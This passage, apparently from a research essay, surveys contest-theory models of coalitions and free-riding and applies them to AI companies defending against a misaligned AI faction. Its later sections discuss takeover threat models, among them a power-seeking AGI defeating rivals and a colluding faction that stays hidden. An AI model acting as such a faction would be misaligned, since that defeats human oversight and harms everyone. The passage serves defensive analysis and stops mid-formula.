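The table's last row describes the extreme case, in which effort is almost no burden up to a fixed limit and impossible beyond it. Every member then works at its limit, so nobody free-rides. The coalition wins in proportion to its numbers, whether the prize is public or private. If effort below the limit is burdensome, members work at the limit only when the stakes are high enough, as in the earlier example with budgets of 10 units.

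### Earlier objections and later models

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, had already challenged the claim that larger groups provide less. In Chamberlin's analysis, an income effect can raise provision as a group grows, and a congestion effect can lower it. Larger groups therefore provide more of "inclusive" goods, which members can share without crowding one another out, and less of "exclusive" goods. Olson's book had considered only the case where members cut their contributions by one unit for every unit that others add.

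Esteban and Ray's model differs from that case whenever marginal cost rises. In the nine-against-one example with an elasticity of one, a member cuts its effort by only about a seventh of a unit when its allies add one unit. Esteban and Ray agree with Chamberlin about public prizes, but show that larger groups can also do better when the prize is private.

Oliver and Marwell discuss goods that cost more when more people share them. A coalition's defense is one of these goods if every new ally brings more systems to protect. Esteban and Ray leave out this extra burden, which could cancel the advantage of having more members.

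Oliver and Marwell also showed that a larger group is more likely to contain somebody willing to pay for everyone. If one computer user in a hundred would cover the whole fee for a network connection, a group of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of getting connected, a group of 100 has about a 60 per cent chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to. Group size could help in this way even with constant marginal cost, where only the keenest ally contributes. But the calculation treats members as random draws from a population, which poorly describes nine leading companies or governments.

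A small fixed cost of taking part can restore Olson's result. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, added such a cost, which a member incurs however little it contributes. They found that large groups fail to provide a good if it is sufficiently rival, meaning that one member's use leaves less for the others.

The contest model gives some idea of why. Suppose nine allies compete for a private prize of 900 with a cost elasticity of one. An ally that stopped contributing while the others continued would lose about 1.6 units on balance. With 90 allies, the loss would be only 0.014 units, so even a tiny fixed cost would be a reason to stay out. With nine, it would take a substantial fixed cost, such as that of setting up a secure channel for sharing threat information.

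The effect of group size can also depend on how many contributors a task needs. Nöldeke and Peña studied a public good that requires all-or-nothing contributions from a fixed number of people (two or more). In the best equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, larger groups obtain the good less often.

Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke's *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* instead fixes the number of people who can shirk before the good is lost. If the burden of cooperating is small enough, there is a stable equilibrium in which each person's chance of cooperating rises with group size and approaches certainty. Neither model includes an opponent, but they suggest that extra allies might weaken a defence that needs any three of its members, and might make each ally more likely to cooperate in a defence that can tolerate at most three shirkers.

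In *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, Nitzan and Ueda criticise Esteban and Ray for assuming that winners split the private part of the prize equally. In their model, each group decides how much of that part to divide equally and how much in proportion to effort, and outsiders can't see the decision. Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones unless the prize is purely private. Groups don't necessarily reward effort as strongly as possible, because that can lead members to put in more effort than is good for them.

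Timing also matters in models where groups choose their sharing rules. The smaller group can win more often if both groups choose at the same time, but according to *Sequential choice of sharing rules in collective contests*, it never does if they choose in turn.

Membership is fixed in all these models. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2026) lets people decide whether to join their group's effort, in a contest that the group with the highest single contribution wins. Telling entrants how many allies they have, and how much each one values winning, raises expected total investment because it reduces free-riding and helps the group coordinate. That total includes every group's investment, so the result doesn't show that one coalition would improve its odds by sharing this information only among its own members.

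Kolmar and Rommeswinkel treat rising marginal cost as a special case of a more general pattern, in which the outcome depends on how a group's strength changes when everyone doubles their effort and when more people share the same total effort. For example, 100,000 people demonstrating for an hour may attract more attention than 10,000 demonstrating for ten hours.

If effort is measured by its cost to members, rising marginal cost favours larger groups because it makes spreading the work more effective. But doubling the cost each member bears then less than doubles the group's strength, which favours smaller groups. With a wholly private prize, these effects balance when the elasticity of marginal cost is one, which is why Esteban and Ray's threshold lies there.

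*Group size and group success in conflicts* (Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, 2020) extends the analysis to prizes that are partly private. If all of a group's members value winning equally, the same two properties determine whether size is an advantage. If their valuations differ, it also depends on the mix of valuations and on how much one member's effort makes another's more useful.

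## How allies' efforts combine: sum, weakest link and best shot

Most of the models so far add up the allies' efforts, so a unit of defence counts for the same whoever supplies it. This assumption is reasonable for a shared fund that pays for security research, but not for nine companies that each hold a copy of the same dangerous AI model, because a thief only has to steal the worst-guarded copy.

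Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways in which efforts can combine, building on a 1983 article by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Varian's examples all involve a walled city:

- Under the sum rule, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on everybody's work added together.
- Under the weakest-link rule, the wall varies in height and the attackers climb over the lowest stretch, so only the smallest contribution counts.
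- Under the best-shot rule, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, so only the largest contribution counts.

Many real systems mix these cases, and one coalition may face all three. Nine AI companies could pool their computing power (a sum), guard copies of a dangerous model (a weakest link) and look for a reliable way to detect a misaligned faction (a best shot, since one company's success would serve everyone).

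### Three allies under each rule

In this example, three allies value winning at 60, 40 and 20, and their single opponent values it at 60. Each unit of effort costs 1. Each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort, but the coalition's effort is counted as its "effective defence", which is the sum, the smallest or the largest of its members' efforts, depending on the case. The last column gives the benchmark for a united coalition.

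| Rule | Who pays | Coalition spends | Effective defence | Opponent spends | Coalition wins | If united |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Keenest ally | 15 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 67% |
| Best shot | Keenest ally | 15 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 67% |
| Best shot | Middle ally | 9.6 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 40% | 67% |
| Weakest link, well coordinated | All equally | 11.25 | 3.75 | 11.25 | 25% | 40% |
| Weakest link, badly coordinated | All equally | 3 | 1 | 6.7 | 13% | 40% |

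Two rules have more than one row in the table because they have more than one equilibrium. The sum rule gives the familiar result that only the ally who most wants to win contributes.

Even a united coalition does worse under the weakest-link rule, because it must spend three units, one from each ally, to gain one more unit of effective defence. Disunity therefore explains only part of the gap between the rules.

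### Weakest link: allies match each other, sometimes at a low level

When all three allies spend 3.75, none of them can save money by relying on the others, because an ally that cuts its effort by one unit lowers the whole coalition's defence by one unit. Spending more than the others adds nothing to that defence. Each ally therefore wants to match the lowest contribution, up to the point where another unit would not be worth its cost even if the others matched it.

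The least keen ally reaches that point first. At 3.75 units, another unit of effective defence would be worth 1 to that ally and 3 to the keenest, but the keenest cannot raise effective defence alone. Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, finds the same pattern when every group in a contest follows this rule. The members who value winning least determine their group's effort, and nobody free-rides.

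But 3.75 is only the highest of many equilibria. If all three allies spend 1 unit, an ally that spends more wastes the extra money, and one that spends less weakens everybody, including itself. So they may stay at 1 unit and win only 13 per cent of the time. They may also stay at any other common level above zero and up to 3.75.

To choose among these equilibria, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, rule out any in which some members could all gain by changing their efforts together while the other side's effort stays the same. Only the highest equilibrium remains. But this test assumes that allies can agree on a joint increase and trust each other to carry it out, which a badly coordinated coalition has failed to do.

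The test also misses a conflict of interest among the allies because it holds the opponent's effort fixed. When each ally raises its effort from 1 unit to 3.75, the opponent raises its own spending from 6.7 to 11.25. As a result, the least keen ally's expected payoff after costs falls from 1.6 units in the badly coordinated equilibrium to 1.25 in the well coordinated one. The other two allies clearly prefer the higher level, but the least keen ally, whose effort they need most, prefers the lower one.

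If all three allies valued winning at 40, they could each spend 9.6 and win 40 per cent of the time, which is what a united coalition would do. Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical members, because each member's share of the cost of raising everyone's effort equals its share of the benefit. Under the weakest-link rule, equal members therefore need to coordinate but have no free-riding to overcome, while unequal members fall short of what a united coalition would do even when they coordinate well.

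A coalition's chance of winning therefore depends on how motivation is spread among its members. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, calculates the equilibria of a contest between two groups of three. Members of the first group value winning at 90, 15 and 15, and members of the second at 60, 30 and 30, so both groups' valuations total 120. The first group wins 60 per cent of the time if efforts add up, and also under the best-shot rule if only the most motivated member of each group exerts effort. Under the weakest-link rule it wins only 33 per cent of the time, even in the best-coordinated equilibrium.

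Lee also finds that keen members have a reason to subsidise the others. In the three-ally example, the keenest ally does best by covering a sixth of the least keen ally's costs. Everybody then spends 4.9 units, the coalition wins 29 per cent of the time instead of 25, and all three allies are slightly better off. But this closes only about a quarter of the gap to the united benchmark. A bigger subsidy would cost the keenest ally more than it gained, partly because the opponent spends more when the defence is stronger.

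Varian finds that when members' costs of effort vary, enlarging a group makes it less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because it is more likely to include somebody with very high costs. Larger groups are more reliable under the sum rule, since only one member with low costs is needed to supply the effort. If one potential ally in ten is careless, nine allies chosen at random have a 61 per cent chance of including at least one careless member.

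### Best shot: one ally pays, and it may be the wrong one

Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, so any ally making a smaller effort would do better to stop. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, show that at most one member of each group makes any effort in equilibrium. There is always an equilibrium in which that member is the one who values winning most, but there may also be equilibria in which it is someone else.

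In the three-ally example, the middle ally might spend 9.6 units. The keenest ally would like a stronger defence, but it cannot add to what the middle ally has supplied. It would have to pay for an entire better defence itself. If it did, it would do best to spend about 15 units, for an expected payoff of 15.6, compared with 24 if it does nothing.

The least keen ally could not get stuck with the job in this way. Its defence would be so weak that the keenest ally would rather replace it. The general condition in the paper by Chowdhury and colleagues compares how much the keenest member and the paying member value winning. The keenest member stays out as long as the ratio of the two is at most

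(1 + √p)²

where p is the coalition's chance of winning with the weaker member's effort. For the middle ally p is 0.4, so the limit is 2.7 and the actual ratio is only 1.5. For the least keen ally the limit is 2.25 and the ratio is 3. Since p is always below one, a member who values winning at least four times as much as each of its allies can never leave the work to them.

Chowdhury and colleagues call this the exploitation of the small by the great, reversing Olson's phrase. They think it could help explain why strong parties join such coalitions. A strong member that always does the work gains little from having allies, but one that can sometimes leave the work to them has a reason to join. However, this weakens the coalition's defence. In the example, the chance of winning falls from 50 to 40 per cent when the wrong ally does the work.

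### The volunteer's dilemma

The allies may also fail to settle who will contribute. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everyone, but each person would prefer that someone else volunteer.

For example, suppose any one ally can stop an attack at a cost of 20, stopping it is worth 100 to each ally, and they cannot agree on who should act. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each acts with some probability. An ally will leave this choice to chance only if acting and waiting are equally attractive, which requires a 20 per cent chance that none of the others will act.

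That figure is the same for a coalition of any size. But the attack succeeds only if the ally itself also fails to act, and each ally is less likely to act when it has more partners to rely on. As a coalition grows from two allies to nine, the chance that each ally acts falls from 80 to 18 per cent, and the chance that nobody acts rises from 4 to 16 per cent.

Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan (2013), in *The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information*, find a similar effect in a contest where members choose how much effort to make and the side with the larger best effort always wins. If there are two sides and every member values winning at 100, the expected best effort on each side is 50 with one active member, 27 with two and 22.5 with three. Some effort is also wasted, because two members of the same side may both work hard when only the larger effort counts.

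When only one side grows, it becomes less likely to win, so the group-size paradox returns even though the prize is public. If each ally values winning as much as a lone opponent does, a single defender wins 50 per cent of the time in this model, three defenders 40 per cent and nine 38 per cent. About a third of the time, none of the nine does anything. If they could agree in advance which ally would act, their chance of winning would return to 50 per cent.

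### When allies' efforts partly depend on each other

Most joint work lies somewhere between the sum and the weakest link. One company's monitoring might be more useful if another company is good at responding to what it finds, but not worthless otherwise. Cheikbossian and Fayat's model, which supplied some of the odds in the previous section, covers cases like this by setting a group's strength equal to

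(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the x's are the members' efforts. When ρ is one, this is the ordinary sum. When ρ is lower, members' efforts make each other more productive. If ρ is a half, for instance, two members who supply 1 unit each have a strength of 4, whereas one member who supplies 2 units has a strength of only 2.

Cheikbossian and Fayat find that any complementarity of this kind gives the larger group an advantage when the prize is public, even with constant marginal cost. If nine allies faced one opponent and all ten valued winning equally, the allies would win 50 per cent of the time if ρ is 1, 63 per cent if it is 0.8 and 90 per cent if it is 0.5. With a wholly private prize, the larger group wins more often if ρ is below a half, and its members are also better off if ρ is below a third, but in Esteban and Ray's model members of a larger group are always worse off with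 a private prize.

These allies still underinvest. If they acted as one, they would win 94 per cent of the time with ρ at 0.8 and 99 per cent with ρ at 0.5. Acting separately divides their odds of winning by nine in both cases, as it does when efforts simply add up.

The larger group's advantage also depends on its members having similar stakes. In their 2013 article *Contests with group-specific public goods and complementarities in efforts*, Kolmar and Rommeswinkel study groups whose members value a public prize differently. According to Cheikbossian and Fayat's summary, such groups do worse when their members' efforts are more complementary, other things being equal. When members need each other's work, a keen member cannot easily make up for a reluctant one.

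Cheikbossian and Fayat leave out negative values of ρ, for which adding a member who works as hard as the others weakens the group. The weakest-link rule is the limit as ρ approaches negative infinity.

### Defending every point against an attacker who needs only one

A defender with several points to protect has a further problem if losing any one means losing everything. Chowdhury and Topolyan describe a 2007 model by the economists Clark and Konrad in which an attacker and a defender divide their resources among several battlefields, and the defender has to win all of them to stop the attacker from winning. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* considers a similar contest in which both sides can buy forces at a constant cost per unit.

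Suppose that a united coalition values winning at 900 and a faction values it at 100, and that each side's chance of winning at a given point equals its share of the total effort there. If there is only one point, the coalition wins 90 per cent of the time. If there are nine and the coalition must hold them all, it outspends the faction by nine to one at every point and has a 90 per cent chance of holding each, but it holds all nine only 39 per cent of the time. It also spends 314 units instead of 81. Unity doesn't help with this, because the difficulty comes entirely from having nine points to defend.

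A divided coalition does far worse. If each of nine allies guards its own point and values the coalition's victory at 100, the two sides spend equally at every point and the coalition holds all nine only 0.2 per cent of the time. An ally has almost no reason to defend its point when at least one of the other eight will probably fall.

This differs from the strict weakest-link rule, under which one ally's extra effort is useless until the others match it. Nine equal allies can do as well as a united coalition under that rule. In this case, an ally's extra effort helps immediately, but eight-ninths of the benefit goes to the other allies, who don't share in the extra effort.

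The 0.2 per cent figure is surely too pessimistic for real companies, which would want to protect their own systems even if another company's had already been breached. Allies may also be able to contain a breach before it spreads, in which case a breach at one wouldn't expose them all.

Chowdhury and Topolyan study conflicts between two groups in which the attackers follow the best-shot rule and the defenders follow the weakest-link rule. Only one attacker exerts effort while the rest free-ride, and all defenders exert the same effort. Limited budgets do not lead more attackers to contribute, whereas under the sum rule they can lead less keen members to do so.

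In one of their examples, competition authorities in several countries are investigating a cartel, and if any of them uncovers one firm's part in it, the whole cartel is exposed. The coalition of authorities is in the easier position because it needs only one success, while every firm must stay hidden. A misaligned faction of many AI systems would be in the firms' position if exposing one system were enough to expose the rest. The allies looking for the faction would then need to find only one system, although each might leave the search to the others.

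### Lessons from computer security

Varian is mainly interested in teams of programmers and system administrators, whose effort determines how reliable their systems are. Under the sum rule, whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work. A company that loses a great deal from a failure may therefore end up fixing a bug that another company could have fixed more cheaply.

The best way to assign liability also depends on the rule. Varian shows that if efforts add up, only the party with the lowest cost of effort needs to be liable for everyone else's losses when the system fails. The others' effort isn't needed, so it doesn't matter that they then have no reason to take care.

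Under the weakest-link rule, every party's effort is essential, but a party that is fully compensated for a failure stops making that effort. A court therefore has to set a standard of care and make any party that falls below it pay the other's losses. The standard also gives everyone an obvious level to aim for, which helps them coordinate when there are multiple equilibria.

When efforts add up, the system is no more reliable if the parties act in turn than if they all act at once, and it is sometimes less reliable, because a party that moves first may deliberately do nothing so that the next one has to do the work. Under the weakest-link rule, acting in turn leads the group to its best equilibrium, because the first mover knows that the others will match its effort up to the limit set by the least willing party, and so it goes straight to that limit.

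## Rivalry among allies and remedies for free-riding

The models so far take the coalition's membership as given, but parties with a common enemy also decide whether to join forces. In the simplest models they have little reason to, because allies free-ride on one another while fighting the enemy and may fight each other over the gains after defeating it. Yet alliances are common, even between parties that expect to fall out later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after defeating Nazi Germany. Economists call this the alliance formation puzzle.

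An alliance can bring its members no gain even without free-riding, as Bloch explains in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (2010). Suppose three parties have fixed strengths of 5, 3 and 2, and each one's chance of winning a prize is its share of the total strength. The middle party wins 30 per cent of the time alone. If it allies with the weakest, the pair beats the strongest party half the time, and the middle party then beats its former ally three times in five, so its overall chance of winning is still 30 per cent. When parties choose how much effort to make, free-riding can leave allies worse off than if they had fought alone.

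### The cost of fighting over the spoils

In the earlier example, two allies who would split a private prize of V equally beat a single opponent one time in three. Ke and colleagues also solve the case in which the allies, if they win, fight each other for the whole prize. Each then spends V/4 on that second fight and wins it half the time, so victory over the common enemy is worth only V/2 − V/4 = V/4 to each, half of what a peaceful split would give them. The allies therefore spend a total of V/25 against the enemy's 4V/25 and win one time in five.

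The table compares this with other arrangements for a prize of 900. A and B are the potential allies and C is their opponent. The second column excludes spending on the internal fight, but the expected payoffs account for it.

| Arrangement | A and B spend against C | C spends | A or B wins | A and B each expect | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance, three-way fight | 400 (partly against each other) | 200 | 67% | 100 | 100 |
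| Allies split the prize | 100 | 200 | 33% | 100 | 400 |
| Allies fight over the prize | 36 | 144 | 20% | 27 | 576 |
| Allies decide as one and split the prize | 225 | 225 | 50% | 112.5 | 225 |

Even if A and B share the prize peacefully, they gain nothing from the alliance. They save effort but win half as often, and C gets all the benefit of the less intense contest. If A and B expect to fight each other afterwards, they would be much better off not allying.

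An internal fight over the prize does more harm to a coalition with more allies. If n allies expect to fight over a prize worth V, victory is worth only V/n² to each, so nine allies would win one time in 82, compared with one in ten if they expected to split the prize peacefully. But allies can fight over only the private part of a prize. Suppose victory gives each of nine allies a public benefit of 100 and a claim on a private pool of 900, and the opponent values winning at 900. The allies then win 18 per cent of the time if they expect to share the pool and 11 per cent if they expect to fight over it.

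Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, tested whether rising marginal cost makes an alliance worthwhile, as it helped large groups in Esteban and Ray's model. They gave three players quadratic effort costs, varied their relative strength, and found no case in which two players would both want to ally if they had to fight each other afterwards. When all three are equally strong, each expects 22 per cent of the prize's value in a three-way fight. If two ally, they expect 15 per cent each and the outsider expects 41 per cent. Even when two equally strong players cared about each other's success, the alliance didn't benefit them unless their interests coincided completely.

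### Why parties ally anyway

In *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, Konrad (2011) surveys factors that the basic model leaves out, including limited budgets, efforts that reinforce each other, information that allies can pass on, and favouritism towards one's own group.

Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, show that spending limits can make an alliance worthwhile, provided they are of intermediate size. In their model, whoever spends most wins the contest. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a strong player can spend up to 40 in each contest, while two weak players can spend up to 25 each. A weak player alone expects no profit, because the strong player can always outspend it. If the weak players pool their spending, they can match the strong player's 40 at a cost of 20 each. They then spend 25 each fighting each other for the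 prize, which leaves each with an average profit of 5.

With budgets below 20, the weak players couldn't match the strong one even together. With budgets above 30, they would waste so much fighting each other that defeating the strong player wouldn't be worth it. The result also depends on the weak players having fresh budgets for the second fight. It fits a coalition whose members can stop the opponent together but not alone.

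Parties may also ally because their combined strength can exceed the sum of their separate strengths. In an example that Bloch reports, strength is the square of a party's resources. Parties with resources of 6, 5 and 2 win 55, 38 and 6 per cent of the time in a three-way fight. If the two weaker parties ally and, after a joint victory, fight each other, they win 50 and 8 per cent of the time, so both gain. Konishi and Pan (2019), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, find that complementary efforts can also make alliances stable, but only if the complementarity is moderate. If it is too strong, everybody joins the same alliance and the whole contest takes place within it.

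*Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (Garfinkel, 2004) treats free-riding as an advantage because it makes the conflict less wasteful. If six parties fight separately over a prize of 900, each expects 25. If they form three pairs, each party expects 50, even though the two winners must then fight each other for the prize. With enough parties, such alliances can be stable. But these gains depend on every side free-riding. A lone opponent that doesn't free-ride takes most of the savings, as C does in the table.

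### When rivalry makes allies spend more

In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler reach almost the opposite conclusion about rivalry from Ke and colleagues. In Niou and Zeigler's model, three parties each divide their resources between fighting and production, and they fight over the resources set aside for production. Two of them ally against the third. If the alliance holds and wins, the allies keep their own remaining resources and divide the enemy's in proportion to their contributions. The measure of rivalry is the probability that the alliance instead collapses into a three-way fight.

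If all three parties have equal resources, the allies win 44 per cent of the time when their alliance cannot collapse, 50 per cent when the probability of collapse is a quarter and 56 per cent when it is a half. These figures count both victories by the intact alliance and cases where it has collapsed and one former ally defeats everyone else. Rivalry makes each ally arm against the other, and the same arms count against the enemy. Moderate rivalry also makes the allies better off, though the gain in this example is at most about 1 per cent and disappears when the probability of collapse is a half.

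Rivalry between allies can reverse the exploitation of the great by the small. In one example, the allies have 46 and 29 per cent of all resources and the enemy has 25 per cent. Without rivalry, the stronger ally commits 37 per cent of its resources and the weaker about 1 per cent. When there is an even chance that the alliance will collapse, the stronger commits 35 per cent and the weaker 45 per cent, because the weaker has more to fear from its partner. At low levels of rivalry, the stronger ally still commits the larger proportion.

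The two models give different results mainly because the allies arm against each other at different times. In the model by Ke and colleagues, the allies arm for their internal fight after the enemy has been defeated, so expecting that fight only makes victory less valuable. In Niou and Zeigler's model, the alliance may collapse at any time, and an ally that has armed against the enemy is also armed against its partner. Their rule for dividing the spoils also rewards contributions, unlike the rule in Ke and colleagues' model.

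This suggests that the effect of rivalry among AI companies could depend on the kind of defence. Computing power bought to fight a misaligned faction would also be useful against commercial rivals, so distrust might encourage companies to buy more of it. Repairing a security flaw in software they all use gives no company an advantage over the others.

Allies may also have to divide the same resources between the fight against the adversary and the fight among themselves. In *Collective Action and Intragroup Conflict with Fixed Budgets*, Konrad and Morath give each member a private budget that it can spend on winning a prize for the group or on the internal fight over that prize. Whatever a member contributes to the group leaves it weaker against its partners, yet the group often overcomes its free-rider problem. In some equilibria both members contribute, and in others a single volunteer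 supplies everything the group needs.

### Rewarding contributions

One remedy for free-riding is to give contributors a larger share of the winnings. Nitzan and Ueda's model uses the mix of equal and effort-based division from Nitzan's *Collective Rent Dissipation* (1991).

Suppose nine allies and one opponent compete for a private prize of 900 at constant marginal cost. The allies win 10 per cent of the time if they split the prize equally, 50 per cent if they divide half by effort and half equally, and 90 per cent if they divide all of it by effort. Dividing half by effort gives the same result as if the allies acted as a single player, and each member expects 25 after costs. Each expects only 9 under the other two rules, because equal division leads to too little effort and dividing everything by effort leads to too much, as members compete for one another's shares. Outsiders who depend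 on the coalition's victory would still prefer that the allies divide everything by effort, since this gives them the best chance of winning.

This remedy requires members to observe each other's efforts and to enforce the division after they have won, when they no longer need each other. Promises may not be enough, since nonbinding declarations of non-aggression did not make peaceful settlement more likely in an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015). The rule also can't reward anybody with the public part of the prize, such as a misaligned faction's defeat.

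Olson's answer was "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on each member's actions and are separate from the common benefit. Suppose nine allies and their opponent each value winning at 100 and the prize is public. If the allies acted as a united coalition, they would spend 9 units each. To make a member want to spend its ninth unit, the coalition would have to refund eight-ninths of the cost, and refunding all 81 units at that rate would take 72 units. A penalty is cheaper because nobody has to pay it if it works. A member that stopped contributing would save 9 units and lose only about 1 unit of expected benefit, so a fine of 8 units would deter it. But someone needs the power to collect the fine, and members must be able to verify individual contributions.

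### Sharing the cost of each unit

Allies need no separate rewards if they share the cost of each extra unit in proportion to the benefits they receive, which is the exception Olson allowed. If nine equal allies each pay a ninth of the cost of every unit, no matter who supplies it, a member that receives a ninth of the benefit wants the same amount supplied as a united coalition would.

The rule also works for unequal members. In the earlier example, three allies value winning at 60, 40 and 20, their opponent values it at 60, and the allies' efforts add up. If the allies pay a half, a third and a sixth of the cost of each unit of defence, they all want the same total, and they win 67 per cent of the time instead of 50.

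Getting the allies to adopt the rule is harder. The keenest ally previously paid for everything, so its expected payoff rises from 15 to 27. The other two were free-riding, and their payoffs fall from 20 to 18 and from 10 to 9. The keenest ally gains enough to compensate them, but it would then be paying them to stop free-riding. The rule also requires members to audit costs and know how much each values winning. An ally can lower its bill by understating its stake or by relabelling ordinary spending as defence.

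### Repeated play

If allies contribute repeatedly, the threat of losing future cooperation can replace fines and contracts. Cheikbossian (2009), in *The Collective Action Problem*, analyses two groups that compete for a private prize in every period. Members of a group contribute what is best for the group as long as its total contribution stays at the agreed level. If the total ever falls short, they all go back to acting selfishly permanently.

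Cheikbossian's formulas cover a rival that acts as a single party. With nine allies and a prize of 900, each ally expects 25 per period from cooperating. It could get 47 once by contributing nothing while the others contributed, but only 9 per period afterwards. Cooperation therefore lasts if members value the next period's payoff at least 58 per cent as much as the current one's. For a group of four, the minimum is 66 per cent. Larger groups sustain cooperation more easily here because selfish behaviour would hurt them more, and this outweighs the greater temptation to free-ride.

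A larger group doesn't have this advantage if the rival group never cooperates. In that case, the smaller group can sustain cooperation more easily. But Cheikbossian concludes that the larger group can sustain cooperation as readily as the smaller one if its members expect any cheating on their side to prompt the rival to start cooperating, which makes the punishment harsher.

The same calculation is more favourable when the prize is public. If nine allies and their opponent each value winning at 100, the allies need to value the next period only about 19 per cent as much as the current one.

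Coalition members can punish a shortfall in their group's total contribution by cutting their own contributions, without needing to observe who fell short. However, this punishment hurts even those who contributed, and a measurement error could trigger it. Members must also be willing to weaken their own defence, even though they would all gain by forgiving the lapse. The threat works only if members expect the relationship to continue, so it could sustain annual spending on preparation but gives little reason to contribute to a final battle that ends the relationship whichever side wins.

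### Delegating to one decision-maker

A coalition can avoid the problem if its members hand their resources to one decision-maker who acts for them all. In the public-prize example with stakes of 100, this raises the chance of victory from 50 to 90 per cent. Members no longer need to monitor every decision about effort, but they must ensure that each member hands over its resources and that the decision-maker uses them for the common purpose. Bloch notes that a group may gain by choosing a delegate who is tougher than its members, because this improves its odds, but if rival groups both do this, they waste more on the conflict.

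Each member would still prefer to stay out while the others delegate. If the other eight delegate, they win 89 per cent of the time, and the ninth contributes nothing and expects 89 units. If it joined, it would expect 81. It would join willingly only if its refusal were likely to make the others abandon the arrangement, since it would then expect about 47 by refusing.

### How the opponent's response can offset cooperation

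When allies solve their free-rider problem, the opponent may respond by spending more. *Defence Expenditures by Countries in Allied and Adversarial Relationships* (Bruce, 1989) adds an arms race to the theory of alliances and finds that a treaty to raise allied defence spending may leave the allies worse off.

The contest model can produce the same result. Suppose two allies each value a public prize at 100 and their opponent values it at 1,000. If the allies decide separately, they spend 8 units in total, the opponent spends 83, and each ally expects a net gain of 5. If they cooperate, they spend 28 units, but the opponent raises its spending to 139 and each ally expects a net gain of only 3.

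Ihori (2000), in *Defense Expenditures and Allied Cooperation*, shows that a bloc may still gain from cooperating when there are many countries on each side. In the contest example, nine allies facing the same lone opponent would each expect 22 units if they cooperated and 8 if they didn't. Cooperation raises the chance of victory from 9 to 17 per cent with two allies and from 9 to 47 per cent with nine. Outsiders who would suffer from a defeat but bear none of the cost would therefore want even the two allies to cooperate. The opponent can cancel part of the gain only if it has resources in reserve, so a faction already spending everything it has couldn't do so.

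## Arguments about an aligned majority facing one misaligned AI faction

Nobody seems to have published a model of this case as a group contest, with several AI companies or governments on one side and a misaligned faction on the other. Writers on AI have argued about it since at least 2019, mostly without contest theory. Economists have formal models of AI races, but the danger in them is usually an accident that becomes more likely as companies speed up, rather than an opponent that chooses how hard to fight.

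### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known argument that the majority would be safe comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who built on earlier work by Jessica Taylor. If an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, the humans who control the rest can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans should keep 99 per cent in total. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano gave that name to the premise that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an equally good one. Christiano also listed ways the premise could fail. For example, if alignment is hard, a group may have no trustworthy AI to copy the strategy with.

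Each group in this argument competes for itself and keeps what it wins, so the groups don't need to coordinate and have no allies to free-ride on. Christiano did not use the contest models from the earlier sections, but they can be applied here. If ten equal parties compete separately for a prize of 900 at constant marginal cost, each wins a tenth of the time, so the nine aligned parties together win 90 per cent of the time. When the nine fought as allies and split the same prize equally, they won only 10 per cent of the time.

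But a company that only wants the faction to lose benefits just as much when another company defeats it. If nine members and the faction each value their side's victory at 100, and the members care about nothing else, the members free-ride and the majority wins half the time. If each member also gains 25 from being the winner itself, and the same spending serves both purposes, the majority's chance rises to 62 per cent. If that gain is 100 instead, the chance rises to 95 per cent. The strategy-stealing argument is therefore more convincing for things that each member wants anyway, such as computing power, than for a warning system that protects everybody equally.

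The aligned majority may also be able to copy a strategy but not want to. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) looks for ways good values could be at an inherent disadvantage. According to a summary of the talk, Carlsmith contrasts good values with "locust-like" value systems that pursue growth and power for their own sake, and considers this a deeper problem than wasteful conflict. A faction of that kind can reinvest everything, while people want to spend some of their resources on living well. An AI that follows its owners' wishes may also copy their mistakes, such as handing resources to a system that only seems trustworthy.

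Humans may also lose the majority of resources they are assumed to start with. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and have more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. This threatens the aligned majority only to the extent that those AIs are misaligned.

### When attack is easier than defence

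The researcher Steven Byrnes was more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Byrnes worried that people would place limits on well-behaved systems that an out-of-control system would not place on itself. The well-behaved systems would have to obey the law and wait for permission, and their owners might not trust them to act alone. Attack may also be easier than defence, in which case defenders would have to protect infrastructure that belongs to other people, many of whom might not cooperate.

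In contest terms, Byrnes's argument is mainly about the resources needed for each unit of effective defence, a problem that free-riding makes worse. A single owner of all the well-behaved systems would face the same legal limits and distrust, but would not have to persuade eight others to contribute.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask whether the first power-seeking AGI would defeat all the others. In their basic model, a second AGI starts developing some time after the first, called the lag. The first wins if

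attack time < lag + defence time

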